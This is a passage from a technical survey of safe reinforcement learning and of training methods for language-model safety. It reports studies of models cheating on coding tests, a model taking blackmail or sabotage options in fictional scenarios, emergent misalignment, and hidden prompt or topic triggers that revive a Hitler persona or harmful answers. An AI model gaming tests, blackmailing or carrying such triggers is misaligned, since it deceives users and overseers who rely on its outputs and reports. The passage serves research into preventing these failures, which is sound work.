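Here π_guide(a|s) is the probability that the guide would have chosen the student's action, and λ is the Lagrangian price of violation. If λ is 0.2, an action that the guide would choose half the time costs the student 0.14, and one that it would choose 1% of the time costs 0.92. As the student learns to stay within the limit, λ falls and the guide's influence fades. The schedule thus depends on how safely the student behaves instead of on how long it has trained. (The full objective also encourages the student to keep its choices varied.)

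The penalty does not prevent the student's first mistakes, so the guide also intervenes. The student starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe event until the episode ends.

Yang and colleagues tested this in three Safety Gym environments, ranging from one hazard in a fixed layout to eight hazards in a layout that changed every episode. They ran each method ten times. Besides their own method, only one that relied on an expert that already knew the task kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on the real task. The student's returns soon became similar to the expert-assisted method's. The student also learned to act safely alone, while the policy trained with the expert's help did not.

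CPO and a Lagrangian learner that started from scratch both broke the limit early on, and neither became safe in the hardest environment. Lowering the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule also failed to keep training safe.

With the penalty but no rescues, the student violated the limit early in training but eventually became safe. Having the guide choose every action during training prevented these early violations, but the student didn't learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task, evidently because it needed practice making its own decisions.

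"Safe" here means only that the average cost stays within a limit. The rescuer takes over only after an unsafe event, so every episode can still contain at least one. The count of violations also leaves out those that occur while the guide itself is being trained. The method moves the dangerous attempts into the laboratory, which works only if the same actions are dangerous there and in deployment.

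### A region with a way back

Demonstrations can also mark out where an agent may go. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, collect every state from the demonstrations and treat anything within a chosen distance of one of them as part of a safe region. The agent also learns a model that predicts the results of its actions. At each step it goes through the following procedure:

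1. It generates many possible action sequences, for example ten steps long, and simulates each one several times.
2. It discards a sequence if any simulation ends outside the region, or if too many simulations break the rule along the way.
3. It picks the sequence that promises to finish the task soonest, carries out the first action and plans again.

The agent may leave the region as long as it has a plan to get back. This lets it find better routes than the demonstrator's. Whenever it completes the task, the states it passed through join the region. SAVED widens the region using past successes and a learned model, whereas SafeOpt needs its smoothness assumption to do so.

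In the main physical experiment, a da Vinci surgical robot learned to tie a knot faster. Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied 100 noisy, hand-engineered demonstrations averaging 34.4 steps. The robot had to wrap the thread with one arm, keeping that arm within a one-centimetre tube around the demonstrated path, while a pre-written program controlled the other arm. Training took 50 attempts and about an hour.

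The robot succeeded in over 75% of its training attempts and occasionally broke the rule. After training, it tied the knot in all 20 trials, averaging 21.9 steps. Two other learners given the same demonstrations succeeded less than 5% of the time. One rarely broke the rule but almost never finished the knot, and the other broke the rule almost every time.

The violations in the knot task resulted partly from a chosen setting, which let the planner accept sequences that broke the rule in up to 20% of simulations. A stricter setting would have left little room to explore inside such a narrow tube. In simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, the planner accepted no predicted violations, and the agent had none in training. The planner still depended on an accurate model and a suitable size for the region. If the region was too small, the agent could barely explore, and if too large, it entered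 unsafe areas.

A region also leaves out the order in which the demonstrator visited its states. When the robot had to trace a figure of eight, it found a shortcut at the crossing, so the researchers had to split the path into two segments. Because the method assumes a fixed goal and nearly the same starting position every time, it suits repetitive work such as suturing better than driving through a city.

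### What reward training does to a good start

The simplest handover is to keep training the cloned policy with reward, but this can destroy its skill almost at once. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and adjust the policy towards actions with high estimates. Uchendu and colleagues started with a moderately good policy and an untrained critic. The critic's estimates were meaningless at first, and adjusting the policy to match them erased its initial skill.

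An agent can lose its caution in the same way. Yang and colleagues also trained CPO and a Lagrangian learner to explore safely, then continued training the same networks on the real task. Starting from the safely trained networks did not make the agents safer and may have done harm. They suspect that a policy trained for one reward adapts badly to another. Similar knowledge did protect the student when it stayed in a separate guide with fixed weights. The Blocker in Pong was also separate from the agent and stayed fixed while the agent learned.

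A trainer who begins with demonstrations still has to protect the agent afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* states that the full safety requirements apply as soon as the policy starts collecting new data, so pretraining on recorded data is no "loophole around safety". Li and colleagues kept their robot arm's recovery policy active during practice, even though the task policy and its value network had already learned from earlier data.

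### Language models that learn from examples first

Developers of language models routinely train on examples before using reward. After pretraining a model on a large body of text, they train it to reproduce good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning with words as actions. They then use reinforcement learning to improve particular skills, often by rewarding each correct answer.

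In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured how many of a model's refusals survive later training on a different task. They fine-tuned an early pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small model, on 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to refuse. Then they rewarded it for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to refusing. Its accuracy on that task rose from almost zero to 59%, while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 16.9 percentage points.

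The training also penalised the model for departing from its fine-tuned version, but this didn't prevent the loss, possibly because the penalty acts on the answers the model gives in training, which were all about arithmetic.

A second version of the model lost only 6.1 points. The two versions differed in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. After fine-tuning, the second version refused no more often than the first, so a test at that stage would not have revealed the difference. The benefit almost vanished when the extra text made up only about 0.01% of pretraining. The extra text also made the second version refuse more harmless requests.

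Drift isn't certain, however. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models kept their safeguards on five adversarial tests after similar reward training in mathematics and coding. It also proves that safety does not degrade if reward and safety are statistically independent and a penalty limits how far training moves the model. Lu and colleagues' small model may have been easier to disturb because it had not yet had most of its pretraining, but no direct comparison settles this.

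The content of the examples also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations in which an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took such an option 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples in which the AI declined a similar opportunity reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own dilemmas, worked at least as well.

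These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the models' behaviour kept improving. But Anthropic's training includes tasks that reward harmless behaviour, whereas Lu and colleagues rewarded only arithmetic. Lasting good behaviour may therefore depend as much on the later reward as on the examples.

Other recent work also favours rewarding the desired behaviour directly. *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that the benefit of safety examples depends heavily on the dataset and the model, and that reinforcement learning with a safety reward gives a better balance between safety and reasoning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended beyond the training areas and persisted under adversarial pressure.

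Demonstrations can teach less if the model will later be trained with a safety reward. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) first trains a model on example answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. These answers don't all have to be safe, as long as they contain useful ways of thinking about a request that the reward can then strengthen. Stopping this first stage early worked better, because a model that copies its examples too closely produces too little variety for reinforcement learning to select from.

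## Do early violations leave lasting traces in reinforcement-learning agents?

Demonstrations reduce early violations, but a trainer with a good simulator may prefer to allow these violations, because a loose limit often helps an agent discover the task. An agent that spent its first million steps breaking a rule may obey it once the limit tightens and still behave differently from an agent trained under the tight limit from the start. This difference is a trace if the early phase caused it and it persists after that phase ends.

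### Two runs with different pasts

To find a trace, a researcher needs two training runs that end under the same limit, only one of which had a permissive phase. The researcher then compares how often the resulting agents exceed the limit in normal use, in unfamiliar conditions and after further training.

Testing agents only in normal use could miss a trace of early violations. Suppose one agent always trained under a strict limit, another began under a permissive one, and both now drive into a hazard in 1% of ordinary episodes. On a floor more slippery than any in training, the rate might rise to 2% for the first agent and 8% for the second, if the second falls back on moves it learned in the permissive phase. Or the two might differ only after someone trains them to move faster, because the second could return to an old habit more quickly than the first could form a new one.

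The runs are also hard to match. If both agents train for the same total number of steps, the one with the permissive phase gets less practice under the final limit. Equalizing that practice gives that agent more training overall. A careful experiment would make both comparisons and repeat each run many times. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results vary between runs on eight simulated robot tasks. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three runs per method, and about 22% with five. An experiment with three runs can therefore easily miss a moderate difference in violations.

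Early violations could cause an agent to get stuck in a policy that breaks the rule, or to lose some of its ability to learn. The agent could also learn something useful about what is dangerous. Researchers have studied all of these effects, but mostly in separate experiments that were not designed to test whether early violations leave lasting traces.

### Stuck on the short route

The clearest example of agents continuing to violate a limit after it was tightened comes from the second RiverGrid layout of Shperberg and colleagues. The final limit lets the agent step on at most one river tile, and a dry route leads around the water to the goal. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both found the dry route when they trained under the one-tile limit throughout, but under each of the three fixed tightening schedules, both ended with a policy that broke the final limit.

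Shperberg and colleagues explain this only briefly. They describe the danger as a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and think that trust-region methods are especially prone to it. The agent probably gets stuck because, under a loose limit, it learns to walk through the water and rarely tries anything else. If the dry route requires six moves along the bank and the agent makes each of them only 5% of the time, it will complete the route about once in 64 million episodes. When the limit tightens, the algorithm has many episodes in which the cost is too high but almost none that reach the goal at a lower cost, and it can change the policy only a little at a time.

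From the start of training, the strict limit penalizes an agent for entering the water, while the agent still moves almost at random and can find the dry route by chance. In the five-tile layout, where strict training made agents freeze, the compliant crossing was a more careful version of the one agents learned under the loose limit. In this layout, the compliant crossing is a different route, so practice in the water doesn't help.

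Under the dynamic schedule, which tightens the constraint at the agent's pace, agents found the dry route with both algorithms. When an agent is stuck, the schedule also adds random noise, which makes the agent retry moves it had almost abandoned. In the example above, raising the probability of each move from 5% to 30% would let the agent complete the dry route about once in 1,400 episodes. Shperberg and colleagues did not test the noise separately from the slower tightening, so either could have made the difference.

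This is a real trace, since agents with the same task and final limit ended up with different violation records because of their earlier training. But RiverGrid is a toy environment, and a fixed schedule reaches the final limit only at the very end. Shperberg and colleagues don't report how long the RiverGrid agents then trained under that limit. More training might have erased the trace, especially with some added noise.

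### Comparisons on larger tasks

Tomilin and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison on tasks with simulated robots. They trained a policy with ordinary PPO and no cost limit for half of the available steps. They then used its parameters to initialize several constrained learners, which trained under the limit for the other half. For comparison, the same learners trained under the limit from start to finish. All the agents faced the hardest version of each task.

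The results depended on the task. In Reacher Reach, a two-jointed arm must touch a target without passing over any of ten hazards. After the switch, every learner except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that policies trained without a limit struggle to adapt to one in this task. FOCOPS also keeps its policy updates within a trust region, so that alone doesn't explain why agents get stuck.

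Starting without a limit helped in Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to walk along a path without stepping into hazards. Agents that trained under the limit throughout became so cautious that they stayed well below it, while agents that first learned to walk without a limit made better use of what it allowed. Starting without a limit brought no improvement in Point Goal, where a small robot drives to goals among obstacles.

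The violations in Reacher Reach may be a trace of the agents' permissive past, or they may reflect a lack of practice. Those agents had only half as many steps under the limit as the others. A third group, trained from scratch under the limit for that smaller number of steps, would have helped separate the two explanations.

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, gave their agents much more time under the final limit. Their method multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the total cost the agent expects to incur in the episode:

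weight = (1 − b^(expected cost − d)) · b^d / (b^d − 1)

With Zhang and Guo's settings, b = 3 and d = 25, an expected cost of 24 leaves about two thirds of the reward, 25 leaves none, and 26 turns a reward of 1 into −2. A small error in the estimate can therefore turn a reward into a penalty, and the network that estimates future cost is least accurate at the start of training. So they begin with a limit of 50, lower it in equal steps to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million training steps, and keep it there for the rest.

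Zhang and Guo compared a limit that starts relaxed with a fixed limit of 25, using the same method in two Safety Gym tasks. The relaxed start mainly affected reward and made little difference to cost. In the easier task, agents under the fixed limit earned much less reward early in training. In the harder task, they earned significantly less, and their results varied more from run to run. Zhang and Guo conclude that an agent can fail to learn an effective policy without a good early period under a relaxed limit.

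In this experiment, only the early strictness had a visible lasting effect. With three runs per task, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in violations. The permissive phase was also mild, since it just doubled the limit. When Koprulu and colleagues removed the safety-first phase from their curriculum, several runs ended with unsafe policies, which suggests the opposite pattern.

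None of these experiments tested the finished agents in unfamiliar conditions or after further training. No known study from 2025 or 2026 makes all three comparisons. The evidence on whether early violations persist therefore consists of one toy example, one ambiguous result on a robot arm and one small experiment in which the violations did not persist.

### A network that stops learning

There is stronger evidence that early training can damage an agent's ability to learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to fit early experience so closely that the agent cannot make good use of later experience.

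To demonstrate this with an extreme case, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past steps and reuses them. Normally the algorithm updates its networks once per step. Here it collected 100 steps and made 100,000 updates on them before returning to normal training. After almost a million further steps, the agent had still not recovered.

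A second experiment showed that the problem was in the agent's network, which could no longer learn from otherwise adequate data. Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave all its stored experience to a new agent with fresh networks and the same settings. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance.

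This suggests that a simple remedy could help: resetting some or all of the network to random values at intervals while keeping the stored experience. In Atari games, Nikishin and colleagues reset only the last of five layers, every 20,000 steps. In robot tasks where the agent received measurements instead of images, they reset the entire network. Resetting raised the average score, calculated from the middle half of the runs, by 26%, 31% and 34% for the three algorithms tested. It helped most when the algorithm made many updates per step. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly, because the agent could relearn from its stored experience. When they also erased that experience, performance suffered badly.

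These experiments measured whether agents lost the ability to learn, not whether they kept violating constraints. The experiments had no cost limit, and the agents' early experience didn't consist of violations. An agent with the same damage might fail to adapt when a limit tightens, and would then keep violating it, but Nikishin and colleagues didn't test this.

The remedy is also risky, since an agent that has just lost part of its network may behave dangerously. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) reports that resetting can cause violations during training, and that an ensemble of agents reduces them. A trainer should therefore reset the agent in a simulator.

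Resetting would not have helped the agents stuck in the river much. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learn from new episodes and don't store old ones, so erasing the whole network would mean starting training over. Starting over under the final limit did work in that layout, but it discards whatever the agents learned in the permissive phase.

### Dead units and growing weights

Later research treats primacy bias as part of a wider problem called plasticity loss, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work and propose a definition that also compares two histories:

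plasticity loss = error of the network with a past − error of a fresh network

Both networks train on the same final task before the researcher measures their errors. If the used network ends with an error of 0.30 and the fresh one with 0.20, the loss is 0.10. The matched-run test makes the same comparison using violations instead of errors.

One possible cause is that parts of the network stop working. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero in every situation the agent meets, the unit is dead, meaning that it contributes nothing and the usual updates no longer change it. Researchers also look for dormant units, which are still active but much less so than the rest of their layer. A unit counts as dormant if its average activity, divided by the average for its layer, is below a chosen threshold. For example,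 a unit averaging 0.02 in a layer that averages 2 scores 0.01.

The network's weights can also grow too large. As an agent improves, its expected reward rises, so the network has to predict larger numbers. Errors in these predictions can then be large, producing large updates that make the weights grow. Large weights can make the error change more abruptly with each update and leave units stuck at one end of their range.

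Klein and colleagues don't regard the causes of plasticity loss as settled. Dead and dormant units may be a symptom rather than a cause. Making many updates per step probably worsens the problem without being its main cause, since agents that make few updates also lose plasticity. The most likely cause is change in the data an agent learns from, but researchers don't yet know exactly how this reduces plasticity. General methods for keeping networks stable, such as limiting the size of the weights, often work better than methods designed for this problem.

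Tightening a limit during training adds another change to the data, because the agent has to give up behaviour that used to earn reward. This might contribute to plasticity loss, but so might a strict limit that makes the agent repeat the same few safe moves. Finding out which does more harm would require measuring plasticity under both kinds of training.

### When early punishment makes an agent timid

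An agent can also learn too much from its early violations. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, link primacy bias to the excessive caution of many constrained agents. They trained an agent to cross an island to a goal without entering the water, using one of four maps in each episode. Entering the water ended the episode with a penalty, and only reaching the goal brought a reward.

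The agent explored at first, then settled into moving back and forth between two or three tiles near the start until time ran out. Its value estimates had become low even for tiles far from the water. When Mani and colleagues gave the agent each tile's distance from the nearest water, it assigned low values only to the risky tiles, kept exploring and learned to reach the goal.

The agents on the riverbank froze in a similar way. Mani and colleagues attribute this to penalties early in training, but their experiment changed what the agent could observe, not when the penalties occurred. To show that timing matters, they would have to compare agents penalized early with agents given the same penalties later. A permissive phase might prevent the freezing if it delays the penalties until the agent has learned the way to the goal.

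In most tasks, nobody can tell the agent how far it is from danger, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to estimate this from the agent's own violations. For each state, the network predicts how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state in one step, two steps and so on, up to a fixed horizon. The agent receives these predictions along with its usual observations. In a driving simulator, the predictions raised CPO's average success rate from 9% to 47% and reduced the total cost during training from 2,715 to 1,997, although the success rates varied widely between runs.

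### Keeping the knowledge and discarding the habit

What the second network learns can also transfer to a new task. Mani and colleagues trained it while a robot learned to press buttons, then used it unchanged while a robot learned to drive to a goal among similar hazards. The robot learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than with ordinary CPO. Training a network from scratch on the new task led to better final performance than reusing the old one unchanged, because the hazards were distributed slightly differently. Letting the old network keep learning on the new task gave both the faster start and the better final performance.

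Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, go further and let the network block dangerous actions. The agent first practises where failures are harmless, for instance in a simulator or at low speed. During this phase, a network called the safety critic learns to estimate the risk of each action in each state. Its estimate, Q, is 1 in a state where the robot has already failed. Otherwise,

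Q(state, action) = γ · the average Q at the next step

where γ is slightly below 1, so that distant failures count for less. With γ = 0.8, an action certain to cause a fall three steps later has a risk of 0.51, and one certain to cause a fall ten steps later has a risk of only 0.11. In the real task, the agent may choose only actions with a risk below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the least risky one it has found. With a threshold of 0.2, the critic would block the first of these actions but allow the second. The trainer has to tune γ and the threshold in the harmless setting, because tuning them in the real task would cause the failures the method is meant to prevent.

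Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in simulation. A robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. While learning the faster speed, it fell in about 5% of attempts with the critic. An agent that practised the same way without a critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent with the critic fell 1% of the time. In a third task, a robot hand dropped a cube least often with the critic but turned it less successfully than an unconstrained agent.

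The agents without a critic had also practised in the harmless setting, but this didn't protect them nearly as well. The useful knowledge was in the separate critic. Similarly, what Yang and colleagues' safe explorer had learned helped only when it stayed in a separate guide. *Recovery RL* (2020) also keeps safety knowledge separate from the task policy. It uses recorded data to learn where violations occur before the agent starts on the task, and a second policy steers the agent back to safety when a violation is likely. It traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation, and three times more efficiently on a physical robot.

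It matters which violations the network learns from. Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic only on episodes in which it was already blocking risky actions. If they included the agent's first, almost random attempts, the critic could rate a careful step as dangerous because a reckless one followed it. Mani and colleagues got better results by training on a wider range of past behaviour than on the current policy's alone, though they also discard the oldest episodes for some algorithms. Their network only informs the agent, so overestimating danger may do less harm than it would in a critic that blocks actions.

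The safety guarantee for the critic assumes that its estimates are exact and that the practice phase covered every state and action the agent will encounter later. If a robot practised only on dry floors, its critic may misjudge the risk on wet ones, because the robot's past violations are useful only to the extent that new dangers resemble the old ones.

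## Do early exceptions leave lasting traces in language models?

Developers choose what text a language model learns from and in what order, which makes traces of early training easier to look for than in a robot. They can teach safety during pretraining, which produces a base model; during supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning) on example conversations; or during reinforcement learning. *ACLArena* (2026) describes a sequence in which safety training is the last step before deployment, but some developers start it during pretraining.

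An early exception can be a delay, where safety training starts late, or a permission, where the model first learns behaviour that the developer will later forbid.

### Starting the safety lessons late

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Depending on the model, they introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text.

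The safety data came from harmful web pages. Another language model rewrote many of them to keep the facts but explain why the material was dangerous. The worst pages became short conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant declines. In one version of the experiment, Sam and colleagues also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, at about one position in twenty, so that the model would learn to predict the tag wherever text was harmful.

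A method called SafeBeam uses the warning tag to generate answers more safely. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam instead develops ten candidate answers in parallel and drops the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

The table shows which starting point produced the safest model in each test.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
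| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against automatically generated attack text | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The mathematics test is the most relevant to lasting effects. Fine-tuning on harmless problems can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and the starting points differed most clearly after this step.

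Sam and colleagues offer hypotheses about why the best time to start safety training differs between ordinary decoding and SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, a model may benefit from learning language and general knowledge first, so that it can connect the safety lessons to what it already knows. If the lessons come too early, it may learn only shallow rules. SafeBeam depends on how accurately the model predicts the warning tag, and a model that has seen the tag from the start has had more practice. Consistent with this, a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly using the internal activations of models that had started safety training early.

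Some evidence counts against the first explanation. If early safety lessons interfered with basic learning, the models that started them early should score lower on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model that started at once averaged 37.2% on seven such tests, compared with 36.7% for the 20% start and 35.6% for the 60% start. It also refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the models that started late, under ordinary decoding.

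An earlier start also means more safety data. The safety phase lasted 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens, depending on when it began. Under ordinary decoding, more safety data did not consistently improve results, so quantity alone can't explain them. Under SafeBeam, the model that started earliest also saw the most tagged text and usually did best, so the effect could come from either the timing or the amount of data.

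This experiment tests the effect of delaying safety data rather than permitting violations early in training. The early phase contained nothing that the later phase discouraged, so the models had nothing to unlearn. The design is closer to the safety-first curricula of Koprulu and colleagues, in which an agent practises on a road without hazards, than to a relaxed cost limit. A test of early permission would start with unfiltered harmful text and add the safety data afterwards.

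The base models that never received safety data were the least safe with ordinary decoding, even though they read only safe text for all 600 billion tokens. Some agents trained behind a shield had a similar weakness because they never learned what was wrong with the actions it blocked. A model apparently needs to read about harmful requests, paired with explanations or refusals, to learn to decline them.

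*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that safety data in pretraining complements later safety training rather than replacing it, and has only a marginal effect on general abilities. The experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that even a small amount of such data near the end of pretraining can help.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Developers sometimes have to train on behaviour they don't want. For example, they may have thousands of useful programs, many of which cheat on their tests, and no easy way to pick out the ones that cheat. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at the same remedy, each in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They add an instruction, the inoculation prompt, that asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training examples, and leave it out when people use the model.

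Tan and colleagues demonstrated the idea by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally carried both habits over to unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered ordinary questions in English, but still often in capitals. It had learned to use Spanish in response to the instruction and capitals as a general habit.

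Wichers and colleagues applied the method to cheating. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a small base model, on Python problems that each came with one test. Every training answer returned the value the test expected. Suppose the problem is to add up the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the test checks that n = 3 gives 14. The cheating program returns 14 for every input, so it passes the visible test but fails two hidden ones, which might expect 1 for n = 1 and 30 for n = 4.

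A model trained with ordinary prompts on code that works only on the given test learns to cheat. Wichers and colleagues therefore added to the training prompts an instruction to write such code. When they later tested the model without that instruction, it cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems than before training, although every training answer was a cheat, presumably because it had learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write any C#, worked much worse.

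### How much protection to expect

Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for the effect. Under an ordinary prompt, training changes the unwanted behaviour by

k · (level that training rewards − level that the inoculation prompt already produces)

where k measures how well a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it.

Suppose a model cheats on 5% of problems under an ordinary prompt, and all the training answers cheat. If the instruction alone makes the untrained model cheat 80% of the time, training can add only 20 percentage points. With k = 1, cheating under an ordinary prompt rises by the same amount, from 5% to 25%. If the instruction produces only 10% cheating, training can add 90 points, and cheating under an ordinary prompt rises to 95%. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, k was consistently close to 1.

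Developers can use the formula to choose an instruction before training, by measuring how much unwanted behaviour each one produces. In four settings, instructions that produced more of it also protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But in the Python example above, none of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, probably because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. The formula therefore predicted no protection, but the method worked.

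Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both playful and empathetic, hoping it would learn only the empathy. Instructing the model to be playful during training suppressed the learning of both traits. Playful answers tend to be warm as well, so the instruction left little empathy for training to add. The same method separated playfulness from brevity much more successfully.

Tan and colleagues explain the protection in a similar way. An answer in Spanish is surprising after an ordinary question but not after an instruction to speak Spanish, so training with the instruction puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. To test this, they first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt for Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. The same experiment with "Alice" and capital letters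 worked less well, so the explanation is incomplete.

The method can also prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful in unrelated ways. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and nearly eliminated the unrelated harmful behaviour, though the models still wrote insecure code when asked to program.

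These two studies used only fine-tuning on fixed examples. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a 2025 study in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. They also note that an instruction to cheat can make a model explore more ways of cheating during reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data instead of learning from fixed examples.

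### The behaviour returns under related prompts

A model that behaves well without the inoculation prompt may not have lost the unwanted behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small set of examples in which the assistant's answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. All the examples shared an unusual formatting instruction. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers to a question with the same formatting.

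Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training ten times with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, four of the ten models never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so in at most 1% of answers. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Seemingly harmless prompts could also raise the rate. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others claim to be Hitler 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which forbids the behaviour, could trigger it.

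A different inoculation prompt for the same data caused fewer problems, and the persona returned only under prompts very similar to that inoculation prompt. The danger therefore depends a good deal on the wording, and developers cannot reliably predict which words will become triggers.

The insecure-code models had the same weakness. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave harmful answers when told to be a "maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Inoculation had made the harmful behaviour conditional on certain prompts, but these included prompts other than the inoculation instruction.

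Many of these experiments trained a model on answers it had not written. So Dubiński and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write its own wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on them. With the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Similar and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

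Inoculation can also make deliberate misuse easier. After inoculation, two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested were more likely to behave badly when asked to.

### Bad examples first, good ones afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a permissive phase followed by a strict one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it showed emergent misalignment, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Finally, they asked it eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a prompt to write the answer as a Python string.

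After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the Python prompt, roughly ten of 2,400 answers (0.41%) were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave none.

This is a trace in the sense used for reinforcement-learning agents, though a faint one. After the bad phase had ended and the model had passed the standard test, a cue from that phase still brought back some of the behaviour. The baseline was the original model, whereas a matched-run test would also include a model trained only on the good examples. However, it's hard to see how the good examples could have caused the misalignment.

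The order of the examples seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code and good conversations in a single training set. With only 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python prompt, more than fifty times the rate after the two-phase training, but less than 0.4% of the time on the plain questions. The two experiments used different amounts of data, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but finishing with only good examples probably removed much of the misalignment that mixing only hid.

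Cues can also be ordinary topics. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model always gave an acceptable answer when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the fish recipes would have had no reason to ask about fishing.

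### Clean examples and removable weights

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, none shows the right behaviour without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation prompting, which sets aside a small number of clean examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. These examples get a variety of other prompts instead, including neutral ones, irrelevant statements and direct negations of the inoculation prompt.

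The method also shows the clean examples more often. If 5% of the data is clean in a training run with 10,000 places, it shows each of the 500 clean examples about five times. These fill 2,500 places, and mixed examples with the inoculation prompt fill the other 7,500.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this on six pairs of behaviours, such as speaking French (wanted) and writing in capitals (unwanted). Under unrelated prompts, the unwanted behaviour in every pair appeared less often than it did after ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour. Showing the same clean examples just as often with the inoculation prompt helped less, so repetition alone didn't account for the improvement. Repeating a 5% clean set worked about as well as using five or ten times as many different clean examples.

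The developer has to choose the clean examples carefully. If bad examples are mixed in, the unwanted behaviour spreads much more, because the model sees it under ordinary prompts. Giving a clean example the inoculation prompt by mistake does little harm, so a developer should leave doubtful examples out of the clean set. The researchers built their clean examples themselves, and finding them in real data may be harder.

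People can still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues cut the behaviour under the inoculation prompt roughly in half by replacing half of the bad answers under that prompt with good ones. They also made the inoculation prompt work mainly when it came with a secret password, which an operator could strip from users' messages.

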